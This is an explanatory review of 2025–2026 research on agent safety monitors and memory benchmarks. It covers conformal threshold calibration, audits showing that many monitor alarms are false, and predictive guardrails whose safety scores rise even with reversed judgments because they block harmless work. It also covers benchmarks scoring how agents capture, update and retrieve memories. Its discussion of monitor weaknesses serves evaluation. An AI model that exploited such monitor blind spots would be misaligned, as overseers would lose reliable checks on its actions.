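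The argument depends on exchangeability, which means that the new harmless cases and the calibration cases must behave as if they were all drawn at random from one pool. Xiao set the raised threshold in nearly this way, but the new templates broke the assumption.

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with the usual one, which chooses a threshold on labelled validation data. The target FPR was 1%. The paper tested three old classifiers that separated legitimate emails from spam and phishing, so the results concern emails, not agents' actions.

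| Classifier | FPR, usual → conformal | Recall, usual → conformal |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained for the task | 0.8% → 0.6% | 99.6% → 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% → 0.8% | 93.8% → 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% → 0.1% | 88.7% → 56.4% |

All three classifiers met the target with the conformal method, but GPT-4o lost a third of its recall. It gave only ten different scores, so the threshold could move only in large steps, and the nearest one that met the target was far stricter than necessary. Averaging three runs per email gave finer scores and raised recall to 73.2%, with the FPR still at about 0.5%. Calibration only picks a point on the monitor's existing ROC curve, so, as Bista and colleagues point out, it can't make a monitor better at telling dangerous from harmless.

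The guarantee also weakened when the calibration emails came from one public collection and the test emails from another. BERT's FPR was 2.1% in that test. Even without such a change, the guarantee applies on average over possible calibration sets, so some sets can produce a higher FPR. With 100 calibration emails, BERT's FPR averaged 0.6%, with an equally large standard deviation. The researchers recommend using at least 1,000.

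An agent's developer may care more about false alarms per session than per action. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) calibrate a single threshold for whole sequences, so that the target false positive rate (FPR) limits the chance of any false alarm in a harmless conversation or solution. They also test a stricter version, which keeps the true FPR below the target for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but usually misses more harmful sequences.

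Their results show that monitors can meet the same FPR target and still differ widely in recall. In one experiment, they monitored step-by-step mathematics for mistakes, using either a separate checking model or the writing model's own confidence in its words. At a target FPR of about 30%, recall was above 90% with the checking model and only around 50% with the writing model's confidence. A developer who knew only that both monitors met the target could not tell which one detected more mistakes.

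### When half the alarms are false

Yan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning for Agent Safety False Alarm Auditing*, collected 510 alarms from monitors built for agents or for general safety checks. The monitors had raised these alarms on two benchmarks of agent transcripts, ATBench and TraceSafe. Of the 510 alarms, 239 (47%) were on transcripts that the benchmarks label as safe.

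| Monitor and benchmark | Alarms | On safe transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian, ATBench | 76 | 57.9% |
| AgentDoG 1.5, ATBench | 56 | 53.6% |
| AgentDoG, TraceSafe | 269 | 45.4% |
| StepGuard, TraceSafe | 109 | 39.4% |

The paper calls this a high false positive rate, but these percentages are the share of alarms raised on safe transcripts (one minus precision), so they depend on how common unsafe transcripts are in each benchmark. On a third benchmark, Agent-SafetyBench, only 8.8% of AgentDoG's alarms and 26.1% of Granite Guardian's were on safe transcripts. The 39% to 58% range is therefore good evidence that these monitors make many mistakes on ATBench and TraceSafe, but it doesn't reliably indicate the rate a company would see.

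More generally, the audit found that a reviewer would not have found false alarms much faster by starting with the alarms that had the lowest danger scores. When Yan and colleagues picked 104 alarms this way, 50 of them (48%) were false, almost the same share as in the whole set. Raising the threshold would therefore have removed true and false alarms in about equal proportions.

Yan and colleagues trained a separate model to rank the alarms, using 40 transcripts per setting that were known to be safe and had raised no alarm. Of the first 104 alarms in the ranking, 65 were false and 39 were genuine. The ranking saves reviewers some time, but they still need to read the alarms at the top of the list before dismissing them.

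### Safety gains from wrong predictions

Some monitors try to predict an action's consequences before the agent acts. For example, a monitor might predict that sending Maria's file to a courier will expose her bank details two steps later. In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested such predictions on recorded runs and then in working agents.

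Because most actions in the recorded runs were harmless, models often had fairly high accuracy while missing many of the risky ones. Several models caught far fewer risks when they had to predict beyond the next action, though their accuracy hardly changed. Some less accurate models had steadier recall (the share of risky actions they caught), so choosing the most accurate model could mean missing more risks.

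In the working agents, a guard blocked any action the model predicted to be too risky and asked the agent to revise it. On office tasks, this raised the safety score of all four agents tested by 3 to 10 points out of 100, and used about six times as many tokens. The safety score falls when an agent uses tools or data, or shares information, in ways the rules forbid. The researchers then altered the predictions to test whether their content mattered. The table gives the results for Qwen3.5-27B.

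| Feedback from the guard | Safety score | Task completion score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8 | 83.6 |
| Normal predictions | 85.1 | 82.4 |
| Explanations replaced with irrelevant text | 88.6 | 71.9 |
| Risk judgments reversed | 90.1 | 13.7 |
| Results of trying the action in a sandbox | 84.7 | 78.3 |

Zhao and colleagues take the persistent safety gains as a sign that the agents weren't really using the predictions. The result with irrelevant text is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the guard kept the original risk judgment and could still block the same actions. The agent lost only the explanation, which mainly reduced task completion. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, removing or garbling the explanations also lowered the safety score, so that agent evidently benefited from them.

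The guard with reversed judgments told agents that risky actions were safe and safe actions were risky, yet Qwen's safety score was the highest in the table. Gemini's was 100, with a task completion score of 4.7. The guard probably blocked most of the harmless work, so the agents did too little to break many rules. A safety score can therefore rise even when the monitor is wrong about nearly everything. One way to check for this would be to add a guard that blocks the same number of actions at random. A monitor with good judgment should beat it on both safety and task completion.

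A correct warning may not help if the agent can't act on it. In one household task, an agent had to pour water into a mug beside a live power strip. The guard blocked the action and advised switching the strip off first, but the simulated strip had no switch. When the agent proposed pouring again, the model put the risk at 0.45, below the threshold of 0.7, and the guard allowed it. The guard was right if judged only on its first verdict, but the run still ended with a safety violation.

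For the household tasks, the researchers also counted how often agents finished the task and passed every safety check. With the guard, this rate rose from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini but fell by between 0.6 and 7.1 percentage points for the other three agents.

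## Inspecting what an agent has stored: FEB-30

An evaluator can assess an agent's memory by reading the memory store directly instead of asking the agent questions. It is hard to know what the store should contain, because the correct contents change whenever a fact does. If the agent had learned from real emails and meetings, someone would have to go through all of them and write down the correct memory after each one.

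Toma and colleagues avoided this work in their benchmark, FEB-30 (Fact Evolution Benchmark). They first decided how 30 sets of facts would change over time, then had language models write documents that reveal each change. The evaluator therefore knows what the agent's memory should contain after every document.

### Documents written from known facts

One of the 30 sequences follows a customer who is moving a database to the cloud.

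| Document | New information |
|---|---|
| 1 | The customer runs PostgreSQL 14 (a database program) on its own servers, and the database holds about 3 TB |
| 2 | The customer is evaluating two cloud databases, Aurora and AlloyDB |
| 3 | The customer has chosen Aurora and will switch in the third quarter of 2025 |
| 4 | Replication is running, and 95% of the stored procedures have passed validation |

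Later documents don't repeat earlier facts, so the system has to retain the size of the database while it processes the next three. Each sequence also specifies the right operation at each step, such as creating a record, updating it, or reinforcing it when a document only confirms what the store already contains.

Six language models took turns writing the 147 documents, 20 of which are only distractions. For the hardest sequences, they inserted the facts into real documents on unrelated subjects. Three other models had to agree that each document supported its facts and added nothing else about the subject. Human reviewers still had to correct the content of 11% of the documents, for example because a document revealed a later fact too early.

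*Ground Truth First* (2026) also fixes the facts before writing any text. Older memory benchmarks such as LoCoMo usually start with conversations and extract the answers afterwards. The paper cites an audit of LoCoMo that found errors in 99 of 1,540 reference answers (6.4%).

Although FEB-30 starts from the facts, its answer key may still be flawed. The expected claims are cumulative, so "evaluating Aurora and AlloyDB" apparently stays on the list after the customer has chosen Aurora. A store that still listed the choice as open would then get credit for an outdated claim.

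### Coverage, updates and false updates

The main measure compares the store with the expected claims after each document:

Claim coverage = (expected claims that at least one record supports) / (all expected claims)

A program looks for records similar in meaning to the claim, and an LLM judge decides whether they support it. After document 2, the store should contain three claims: the current database program, its size and the two candidates. If only the size is missing, coverage is 2/3, or 0.67. The score for a sequence is the average coverage over its documents.

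Two further measures concern changes to the store:

Update detection recall = (steps that require a change and after which the store changed) / (all steps that require a change)

False update rate = (steps that only confirm a fact but after which the store changed) / (all steps that only confirm a fact)

Documents 2, 3 and 4 require a change. If the store changes after only two of them, update detection recall is 0.67. The formula counts any change, right or wrong, so a system that recorded AlloyDB as the customer's choice would still get credit for detecting the update. None of the four documents merely confirms a fact, so the false update rate for this sequence is undefined.

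### Why an outdated record needs another measure

Suppose the store also contains an old record giving the size of the database as 1 TB. Coverage is still 0.67, because it depends only on the expected claims. Detecting the old record requires a measure of memory faithfulness, meaning whether the sources support what is in the store and whether it is still current. The simplest one is a form of precision:

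Memory precision = (records that the sources support and that are still current) / (all records)

| Contents of the store after document 2 | Coverage | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Two of the three expected claims | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| The same two claims and the outdated size | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| All three claims and the outdated size | 1.00 | 0.75 |

FEB-30 has no such measure. It counts the records in the store, which average 16.6 per sequence, but the count doesn't separate outdated or duplicate records from useful details.

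Outdated records can make an agent's answers much less accurate even when the search ranks a good record first. *StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested memory systems on real facts that had changed, such as which team an athlete plays for. Two systems returned the same first result for all 468 questions, but one kept every old version of a fact and the other tried to replace them. When the records showed no dates, the accuracy of the answers differed by 29.5 percentage points with one model and 65.6 with another. A metric based only on the first result would have given the two systems the same score. Murshed also measured how often the first five results contained both a current and an outdated version of the fact, and this measure ranked the two systems correctly.

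Correcting a fact may not be enough if the store also contains conclusions that the agent drew from it. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), agents answered 90.7% of 462 questions correctly when the source fact was right but an outdated conclusion remained. Removing the conclusion raised accuracy to 99.6%. Replacing it with an unrelated statement of the same length gave 99.1%, so the harm came from the conclusion's content, not the added length.

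### Invented, wrong and omitted memories: HaluMem

Toma and colleagues call FEB-30 the first benchmark designed for inspecting memory directly, but *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) had already compared stored memories with an annotated list. It uses long conversations between an AI assistant and 20 simulated users, with 14,948 annotated memories, and scores extraction (what the system stores from a conversation) separately from updating.

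For extraction, recall is the share of expected memories that the system stored. Accuracy is the average score of the memories it did store:

Accuracy = (sum of the scores of all extracted memories) / (number of extracted memories)

A memory scores 1 if the conversation fully supports it, 0.5 if only part of it is right, and 0 if it is entirely invented or wrong. Omitting memories lowers recall, and inventing them or getting them wrong lowers accuracy.

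The conversations also contain traps, in which the assistant mentions something false about the user and the user doesn't respond to it. For example, the refund assistant might remark that Maria prefers store credit, and Maria might carry on describing her coffee machine. False memory resistance is the share of these false remarks that the system doesn't store.

An update is correct if the store contains the complete new version and has replaced the old one or marked it as outdated. An update is wrong if the new version contradicts the facts, and omitted if the new version is missing or incomplete. For example, if Maria changes her bank card, storing the wrong card number is a wrong update and storing nothing is an omission. All three rates are fractions of the total number of required updates.

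The table shows results for the shorter version of the benchmark, with GPT-4o as the judge.

| System | Recall | Accuracy | False memory resistance | Updates correct | Updates wrong | Updates omitted | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 44.9% | 62.1% | 0.4% | 37.5% | 67.2% |
| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 56.8% | 25.5% | 0.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 51.8% | 16.4% | 1.2% | 82.5% | 54.1% |
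| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 80.8% | 5.2% | 0.6% | 94.3% | 35.3% |
| Zep | not available | not available | not available | 47.3% | 0.4% | 52.3% | 55.5% |

Memobase resisted the most false memories, but it also stored the fewest true ones, and a system that stored nothing would score 100% on resistance. The rates of wrong updates also make most systems look better than they are, because those systems made so few updates. Counting only updates that were either correct or wrong, nearly 10% of Memobase's were wrong, compared with under 2% of Mem0's.

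HaluMem may still miss outdated records. When the LLM judge scores recall, it ignores extra entries and, if entries conflict, gives credit for the best one. The instructions for judging updates require the system to deal with the old version. But under the definitions, a correct new record next to an uncorrected old one is neither wrong nor omitted, so it seems to belong in a fourth category, "other". The three published rates add up to almost exactly 100% for every system, so that category is practically empty. Perhaps the systems rarely left old versions behind, or the judge overlooked them or counted them as omissions.

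Several of the HaluMem researchers also co-wrote the paper on MemOS, the system with the best overall results. Newer systems store information more accurately. *MemReader* (2026) reports 96.6% recall and correct updates in 94.6% of cases on the same data, but MemOS still answered more questions correctly, so more accurate storage evidently isn't enough to produce the best answers.

Inspecting stored memories isn't always practical. Chen and colleagues couldn't score Zep's extraction because they found no function in Zep that returns all the memories from one conversation.

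### Memory scores and answer scores in FEB-30

Toma and colleagues ran one memory system on all 30 sequences 11 times. They scored the store by claim coverage and also asked the system a question about each sequence after the last document. For the database migration, they asked for its source, target, timeline and status. An LLM judge gave each answer full credit, half credit or none.

| Category | Sequences | Claim coverage | Answer score | Operations correctly classified |
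|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM compensation | 5 | 82.2% | 54.5% | 41.7% |
| Retrieval bottleneck | 5 | 60.3% | 50.9% | 4.5% |
| Choosing the right operation | 4 | 70.8% | 48.9% | 30.7% |
| Merging information | 6 | 52.8% | 49.2% | 17.4% |
| Changes over time | 5 | 59.3% | 47.3% | 0.4% |
| Several authors | 5 | 41.5% | 41.8% | 28.8% |
| All | 30 | 60.6% | 48.8% | 20.1% |

Coverage and answer scores had a correlation of only 0.42 over the 330 results. Averaging each sequence over its 11 runs, which removes some of the chance variation, raises the correlation to 0.55. In 21% of cases, one score was above 50% and the other below, so a developer who looked only at the answers would have reached the opposite verdict on the memory from one who looked at coverage.

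The system chose the right operation only 20.1% of the time. In the category about changes over time, it was right in 0.4% of cases, even though update detection recall was 90.6%. The store usually changed when it should have, but apparently not in the right way. Toma and colleagues suggest that the system often created a new record instead of updating the old one, which scatters a fact over several records.

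The false update rate was 22.2%, which may be partly because the system is instructed to choose "update" when in doubt. The true rate could be higher. The 22.2% is an average over all 30 sequences, and two categories, including the one with the database migration, have a rate of exactly 0% in every run. If the ten sequences in those categories contain no steps that merely confirm a fact, their rate is undefined and the average should cover only the other 20 sequences, which gives 33%.

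All these results come from one system. The gap between coverage and answers remained when the researchers tried a simpler version, a different set of documents and a newer language model, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one configuration. Systems with a different design might not show the same gap.

### Did the model compensate for bad memory?

Toma and colleagues designed the first category to show LLM compensation, where the memory is wrong but the model answers correctly. Instead, coverage was higher than the answer score, at 82.2% compared with 54.5%. Over the whole benchmark, coverage exceeded the answer score by more than five points in 18 sequences and fell below it by more than five points in only three. In those three, every answer got half credit, which is weak evidence of compensation.

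The pattern fits a retrieval bottleneck better, because a system that stores a fact but fails to find it would score higher on coverage than on answers. Still, FEB-30 doesn't establish that retrieval caused the gap, which was only 9 points in the category built to make retrieval difficult, compared with 28 in the compensation category.

Part of the gap may come from the scoring. A store with three of four expected claims has 75% coverage, while an answer with the same three claims gets half credit, or 50%. In 16 of the 30 sequences, the answer score was exactly 50% in every run, so the judge probably gave half credit each time. Coverage is also averaged over all the documents, while the question comes after the last one. Average coverage was 65% after the first document and 50% after the fifth, although only the longer and mostly harder sequences have a fifth. Comparing final answers with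 final coverage would have been fairer.

Coverage also can't detect most of the faults that the compensation category was designed to produce. The category's sequences involve duplicates, outdated facts and unresolved contradictions. These don't lower coverage if a correct record is also stored, so the 82.2% doesn't show that the memory was good. Contradictory records may have led the model to wrong answers, as outdated records did in StaleBench.

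A better test of retrieval is to keep the questions and the answering model the same and change only how much of the store the model can read. *MemAudit* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) did this with 50 simulated users, each with 31 hidden characteristics such as skills, past experiences and preferences. After the agent had helped a user with a series of tasks, another model tried to reconstruct the characteristics from the agent's memory. A judge graded each reconstruction from 0 to 1.

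| Memory system | Reading the whole store | Reading five retrieved records |
|---|---|---|
| Complete conversations | 0.624 | 0.503 |
| Mem0 | 0.613 | 0.473 |
| A-Mem | 0.611 | 0.540 |

Scores fell by 0.07 to 0.14 when the model could read only what the search returned, which is good evidence of a retrieval bottleneck. But scores were far from 1 even when the model could read the whole store. Ma and colleagues estimate that about 94% of the characteristics either came up in conversation or were recoverable anyway, so most of the loss happened before retrieval or when the model interpreted the records.

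An agent can also make errors after retrieving the relevant memory, as happened in 61% to 62% of the errors across three memory systems in *MemSyco-Bench* (2026). That benchmark tests cases where an agent may rely too much on its memories, so the share may be lower in ordinary use. To find the cause in FEB-30, the researchers could give the answering model the whole store and, separately, only the correct claims. If the answers improved with the whole store, retrieval would be at fault, but if they improved only with the correct claims, the problem would be the store's contents.

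### A miss rate that doesn't fit the coverage

FEB-30's results also include a miss rate of 71.4%, the share of expected claims missing from the store. The appendix describes this as the complement of coverage, but coverage is 60.6%, so its complement is 39.4%.

Half credit could account for most of the difference. The judge gives 0.5 when a record is related to a claim but incomplete. If the miss rate counts these claims as missing, 28.6% of the claims earned full credit and the rest earned at most half. Coverage could then be as high as 28.6% + 71.4%/2, or 64.3%, which is consistent with 60.6%.

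The sequence about duplicate records contradicts this explanation. It has 100% coverage in all 11 runs but a miss rate of 17%. Coverage of 100% requires full credit for every claim after every document, so nothing should be missing. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. If half credit explains most of the other results, 60.6% is generous, because the store would fully support fewer than a third of the expected claims.

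### Judging memory by what the agent does

Some developers reject inspection altogether. Toma and colleagues cite a practitioners' guide that calls it an anti-pattern, a common practice that does more harm than good. There is a reasonable case for this view, since one system may store short facts and another whole conversations, and either helps the user only if the agent acts correctly.

Tests of behavior have a weakness too, because an agent may pass them without any memory. In MemAudit, an agent with its memory switched off completed 99.9% of the tasks, the same share as the agents with memory.

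*DolphinBench* (Rathi, Yadav and Singh, 2026) is designed to prevent this. It contains several years of messages from three fictional people to their AI agents, about 500,000 tokens for each person. The agents then receive 600 tasks that depend on this history. In one, Morgan, a startup founder who once mentioned going to Blue Bottle when out early, says that it's early and asks for a small latte. The agent has to order from Blue Bottle, although Morgan doesn't name a café or mention a preference. A direct question about Morgan's favorite café would have told the agent what to look up.

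The researchers checked every task by having GPT-5.6 Luna, as the agent, attempt it twice with the relevant messages and twice without them. They kept a task only if the model succeeded both times with the messages and failed both times without them. This rules out most tasks that don't need memory, but some guessable ones may remain. For example, an agent with a one in five chance of guessing the right café would still fail both attempts without the messages 64% of the time.

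The table shows the share of tasks completed with different memory systems. Hermes and Claude Code are the software that runs the agents.

| Memory system | Hermes with GPT-5.6 Luna | Hermes with MiniMax M3 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in memory | 65.7% | 26.5% | 26.3% |
| Mem0 | 70.7% | 47.8% | 32.3% |
| Honcho | 68.5% | 47.3% | 35.8% |
| Hindsight | 69.5% | 41.0% | not tested |
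| Supermemory | 59.2% | 20.0% | not tested |

The researchers work for Mem0, whose product came first with both Hermes agents. With Luna, it led Hindsight by seven tasks out of 600, too few to establish which is better. Mem0's larger gain with MiniMax M3, from 26.5% to 47.8%, is much harder to attribute to chance. DolphinBench also reports that, with Luna, Mem0 added five points and raised the total cost from $61 to $96.

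These scores measure memory and the rest of the agent together. The check showed that Luna could do every task when given the right messages, so its failures mostly come from problems with storing, finding or using memories. The other two models weren't checked this way, so MiniMax M3 may fail some tasks even with perfect memory. Running it with the relevant messages would show how many. Even for Luna, you can't tell from a failed coffee order whether the store lacked the preference, the search missed it or the agent never searched.

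A memory system also has duties that don't affect whether a task succeeds. In *HEAMS*, Goel, Lavoie and colleagues (2026) argue that a memory system, as the custodian of its user's information, should correct or delete records on request and report truthfully what it has stored. An agent could order the right coffee and still keep a medical detail that Morgan had asked it to delete. In their experiments, systems that performed tasks well sometimes did poorly on privacy, security and user control.

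Some evidence suggests that developers get better results by using both kinds of score. In *CMI-Mem*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to manage an agent's memory. They rewarded it for correct answers and for storing relevant information that was not already in the store. Combining the two rewards gave the highest accuracy. The storage reward alone did worse because nothing tied it to the final task. That reward measures new information, not correctness, so the result only indirectly supports checks like FEB-30's.

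The refund assistant needs both kinds of test. The shop could have a test customer announce a new bank card, then check that the assistant's memory contains the new card and no longer lists the old one as current. A week later, the customer could ask for a refund without mentioning either card, and the shop could check which card the money went to.

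## Scoring each stage of memory: DyadMem

If Maria's refund goes to her closed card, any of four steps could have failed: recording the new card, removing the old one, looking up the right record or answering from it. Inspecting the memory store, as FEB-30 does, checks only the first two. *DyadMem* (Tao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) scores all four steps on the same conversations, then tests how well the model answers when it has to do everything itself.

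The benchmark, published in October 2026, contains 3,065 simulated histories of a user and an assistant. Each history has about 17 sessions and 20 questions. GPT-5.4 wrote the conversations first, and the reference memories come from the finished text. Nine reviewers checked the memories, the changes to them and the answers against that text, and dropped 935 of the original 4,000 histories.

A reference memory can describe the user ("Maria is a member"), a fact she supplied, or an event ("Maria asked how long refunds take"). Three other types describe how this assistant should work with this user, such as "give Maria the amount first, then the explanation".

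### Correct inputs for each stage

| Stage | What the model receives | Reference | Main metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | One session and its date | The memories that session should produce | F1 |
| Update | The session, its correct memories, and the correct store from before it | The entries to add and delete | Average of two F1 scores |
| Retrieval | A question and the correct final store | The entries needed for the answer | Recall@n |
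| Answering | A question and exactly the entries it needs | The correct answer | Share correct |

Each stage starts from correct inputs, so an earlier mistake can't lower a later score. A model that captures nothing in the first test can still get a perfect score in the third.

For capture, F1 combines the precision and recall of the model's entries, measured against the reference memories:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

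F1 is closer to the lower of precision and recall. Kimi-K3, for example, has a precision of 58.3% and a recall of 18.6%, so its F1 is 28.1%.

In the update test, the entries in the store are numbered. If Maria changes her card, the model should delete the entry for the old card by its number and add one for the new card. A program compares deletions by number and additions by meaning, calculates an F1 score for each, and averages the two. Deleting the wrong entries therefore lowers a model's score even if it adds entries well.

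The paper calls the retrieval stage Recall. The main metric for this stage, Recall@n, is Recall@k with k set to the number of entries the question needs, so a perfect ranking always scores 1.

GPT-5-mini judges the answers. Every question has an answer in the correct store, so declining to answer counts as wrong.

### Good answers from correct memories, poor ones from the model's own

Tao and colleagues apply gold substitution to the whole memory at once. In the Gold-Memory test, the model answers from the reference entries that the question needs. In the Full-Pipeline test, it builds its own store session by session, picks up to 16 entries from it and answers from those. Both tests use the same questions.

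The table gives averages for 16 open-weight and 4 proprietary models, and the results of two individual models. All figures are percentages.

| | Open-weight average | Proprietary average | Kimi-K3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture precision | 54.0 | 61.2 | 58.3 | 72.5 |
| Capture recall | 15.1 | 18.3 | 18.6 | 24.3 |
| Update score | 18.6 | 24.5 | 31.7 | 28.0 |
| Retrieval (Recall@n) | 50.6 | 54.6 | 62.1 | 58.9 |
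| Correct, Gold-Memory | 90.6 | 91.2 | 95.0 | 85.2 |
| Correct, Full-Pipeline | 47.7 | 57.4 | 74.9 | 42.4 |
| Declined to answer, Full-Pipeline | 30.6 | 24.6 | 9.2 | 42.1 |
| Correct answers without support in the retrieved memories | 13.7 | 9.8 | 7.9 | 4.0 |

Open-weight and proprietary models both answer about 91% of the questions correctly when given the right memories. When they use their own memory stores instead, the open-weight models lose 43 points on average and the proprietary models lose 34.

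The scores show problems at every stage. Models store too little, with a median of about 75 entries in their final stores, compared with 324 in the reference. In retrieval, the leading models rank a needed entry first for 85% to 89% of questions, but no model's Recall@n exceeds 63%, so even the leading models often miss other entries they need.

Deletions look worst. On average, 84% of deletions by open-weight models and 78% of those by proprietary models removed an entry that the reference keeps. The damage in use could be greater, because the update test covers only the 20,590 sessions in which something should change. Any deletion in the other 60% of sessions would also be a mistake, but the test doesn't count these.

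Agents can still fail at the last stage, despite the 91%. *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026) also gave models the exact memories each task needed. The models answered nearly all the questions but still failed many tasks that required calling tools or producing documents. Telling them which tools to call, in what order, and where to find each input helped a lot. Similarly, the refund assistant could name Maria's new card when asked and still enter the wrong one in the payment form.

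### Two models whose rankings reverse

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best capture score of the 20 models, in both precision and recall, but it comes 14th in the Full-Pipeline test. Kimi-K3 comes first in that test, although it captured only 18.6% of the reference memories.

Refusals explain much of the difference. Gemini declined 42.1% of the questions and Kimi-K3 declined 9.2%. Of the questions they answered, Gemini got 73% right and Kimi-K3 got 82%, which narrows the gap from 32 points to 9. Gemini would rank ninth by this measure. The comparison is still imperfect because the models answered different sets of questions, and Gemini may have skipped the hard ones. Gemini also scored below average in the Gold-Memory test, so memory alone doesn't explain its weaker result.

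Tao and colleagues call the refusals "over-abstention", which is a bit harsh. The answer is always in the reference store, but it may well be missing from the store the model built, in which case the model is right to decline. The benchmark scores such a refusal as zero, the same as a wrong guess.

Guessing can also raise a score. Qwen3-4B beats Qwen3.5-9B in the Full-Pipeline test, 43.6% to 38.1%, although the larger model is better at capture, updating, retrieval and answering from correct memories. Qwen3.5-9B declined to answer 43% of the questions, partly because its retrieval returned nothing for 19% of them. Qwen3-4B declined only 16%, but 27% of its correct answers weren't supported by the memories it retrieved. If only correct, supported answers count, Qwen3.5-9B leads 34.2% to 31.7%. Kimi-K3 still scores high by this stricter count, at 69.3%.

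The pattern holds beyond these pairs. Spearman's rank correlation with Full-Pipeline accuracy, calculated from the published scores of all 20 models, differs a lot between the components:

| Score | Rank correlation with Full-Pipeline accuracy |
|---|---|
| Capture F1 | 0.30 |
| Retrieval (Recall@n) | 0.57 |
| Update score | 0.72 |
| Gold-Memory accuracy | 0.85 |
| Share of questions declined | −0.94 |

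With only 20 models, the true correlation for capture, measured at 0.30, could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.7. The −0.94 correlation is partly automatic, because each refusal counts as a wrong answer. But a developer who chose a model by its capture score would have done badly here, since Llama-3.1-8B ranks third on capture and 19th in the Full-Pipeline test.

The capture score can still be useful, because a better capturing model might well improve an assistant whose other parts stay the same. DyadMem doesn't test this. Each model in the comparison performs all four stages, so models that differ in capture also differ in how they retrieve and answer.

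### Why the gap is one number

Kimi-K3's answer score is 20.1 points lower in the Full-Pipeline test, where it uses its own memory, than in the Gold-Memory test. As the paper warns, this total loss can't be divided among capture, updating and retrieval. The Gold-Memory test corrects all three at once. It also leaves out irrelevant entries, which the model has to ignore in the Full-Pipeline test, so some of the loss may even come from answering.

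The stage scores can't divide it either. Retrieval is scored on a reference store of about 324 entries, but in the full pipeline the model usually searches a much smaller store of its own. An error can also disappear later, because the update stage rereads the session and can add a memory that the capture stage missed.

Dividing the loss takes more runs, in which correct outputs replace the model's own one stage at a time.

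| Run | Capture | Update | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-Pipeline | Model's own | Model's own | Model's own |
| Correct captures | Reference | Model's own | Model's own |
| Correct store | Reference | Reference | Model's own |
| Gold-Memory | Reference | Reference | Reference |

The differences between neighbouring rows add up to the whole gap. The first difference is the gain from correct captures, the second is the added gain from correct updates, and the third is the added gain from correct retrieval. Tao and colleagues ran the third row but left it out of their main results. Including it would at least separate retrieval from the two stages that build the store.

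The shares depend on the order of the replacements, though. In an invented example, an assistant answers 50% of questions correctly with its own store and retrieval. A correct store raises this to 70%, correct retrieval from its own store raises it to 55%, and both together raise it to 90%. Correcting the store therefore adds 20 points if the developer does it first and 35 if second. Correcting retrieval adds 5 points if done first and 20 if second. Each correction adds more once the other is in place, since good retrieval can't find a record that doesn't exist.

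The Shapley value, a method from game theory, deals with this by averaging a part's gain over every possible order. The store gets 27.5 points and retrieval 12.5, which add up to 40. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses it for agents with four modules: planning, reasoning, action and reflection. The paper swaps a stronger or different model into every combination of modules, which takes 2⁴ = 16 runs. This divides the total fairly, but a developer who can fix only one part needs to know how much that fix gains with everything else unchanged, and an average doesn't show that.

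Testing each of DyadMem's three memory stages with both the model's output and the correct output would require eight combinations, and some are hard to construct. For example, to test correct retrieval from a store that the model built, somebody has to label that store, because the existing labels refer to reference entries. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by planting specific values in the conversations, so a program can find them in any store. It then measures accuracy under three conditions: with the agent unchanged (A₁), with perfect retrieval from the agent's store (A₂), and with the relevant passages of the original conversation supplied directly (A₃).

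- Retrieval error = A₂ − A₁
- Writing error = A₃ − A₂
- Error in using the evidence = 1 − A₃

For a system that stores the raw conversation, DyadMem found that most errors occurred at retrieval, where a stronger answering model helped little. The paper treats these figures as a guide to which stage probably needs repair, not as an exact division of causes.

A typical model-built store in DyadMem has only about 75 entries, so a developer could check retrieval more easily by skipping it and putting the whole store into the prompt. If accuracy hardly rose, most of the loss would come from what the store contains or how the model reads it.

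In an experiment in the paper's appendix, Tao and colleagues used other retrieval programs to choose entries from the stores that five models had built. The best program raised four models' scores by only 1 to 5 points and slightly lowered the fifth's. Qwen3-4B gained the most, 4.9 points out of a gap of 44.7. None of these programs retrieves perfectly, so better retrieval could raise scores further. Still, the small gains make it unlikely that choosing the wrong entries explains most of the loss for these models.

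The same experiment shows that a retrieval score on one store can be a poor predictor of results on another. On the reference store, Qwen3.8-27B had a Recall@n of 60.3%, and the best program had 41.3%. On the store that the model had built, their choices led to almost the same share of correct answers, 53.8% and 53.3%. Such a store is so small that a list of 16 entries typically covers about a fifth of it, which makes the choice less important.

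Studies that substitute correct outputs in other memory systems have found the main fault in different places. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) compared a complete, curated memory with what systems extracted themselves, on cases where a user's memories conflict. The systems failed mainly in building the memory, often keeping the relevant content but losing the fact that it conflicted. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) examined 722 cases in which the agent could state a preference when asked but failed to act on it. The researchers first supplied the passage containing the preference and, if that didn't help, a plain statement of it. Most often, only the plain statement helped, so the agent had trouble extracting the preference from the conversation.

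### Is capture really that poor?

Kimi-K3's recall of 18.6% is hard to reconcile with its answers. If it had stored a random 18.6% of the reference memories, it would have both memories for only about 3% of the questions that need two. Yet it answered 72% of those questions correctly, and 76% of the questions that need seven. Guessing can't explain this, because the judge found support in the retrieved memories for 92% of its correct answers. Either most of the memories it missed don't matter to the questions, or the recall score undercounts what it stored. Memories added at the update stage may also help.

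The reference lists include many things that a sensible assistant might not record. In one published sample, a short conversation about how the user describes her job has 29 reference memories, 24 of them events. One of these records that the user said the assistant's suggested wording was better. A second session has 23 memories, 16 of them events.

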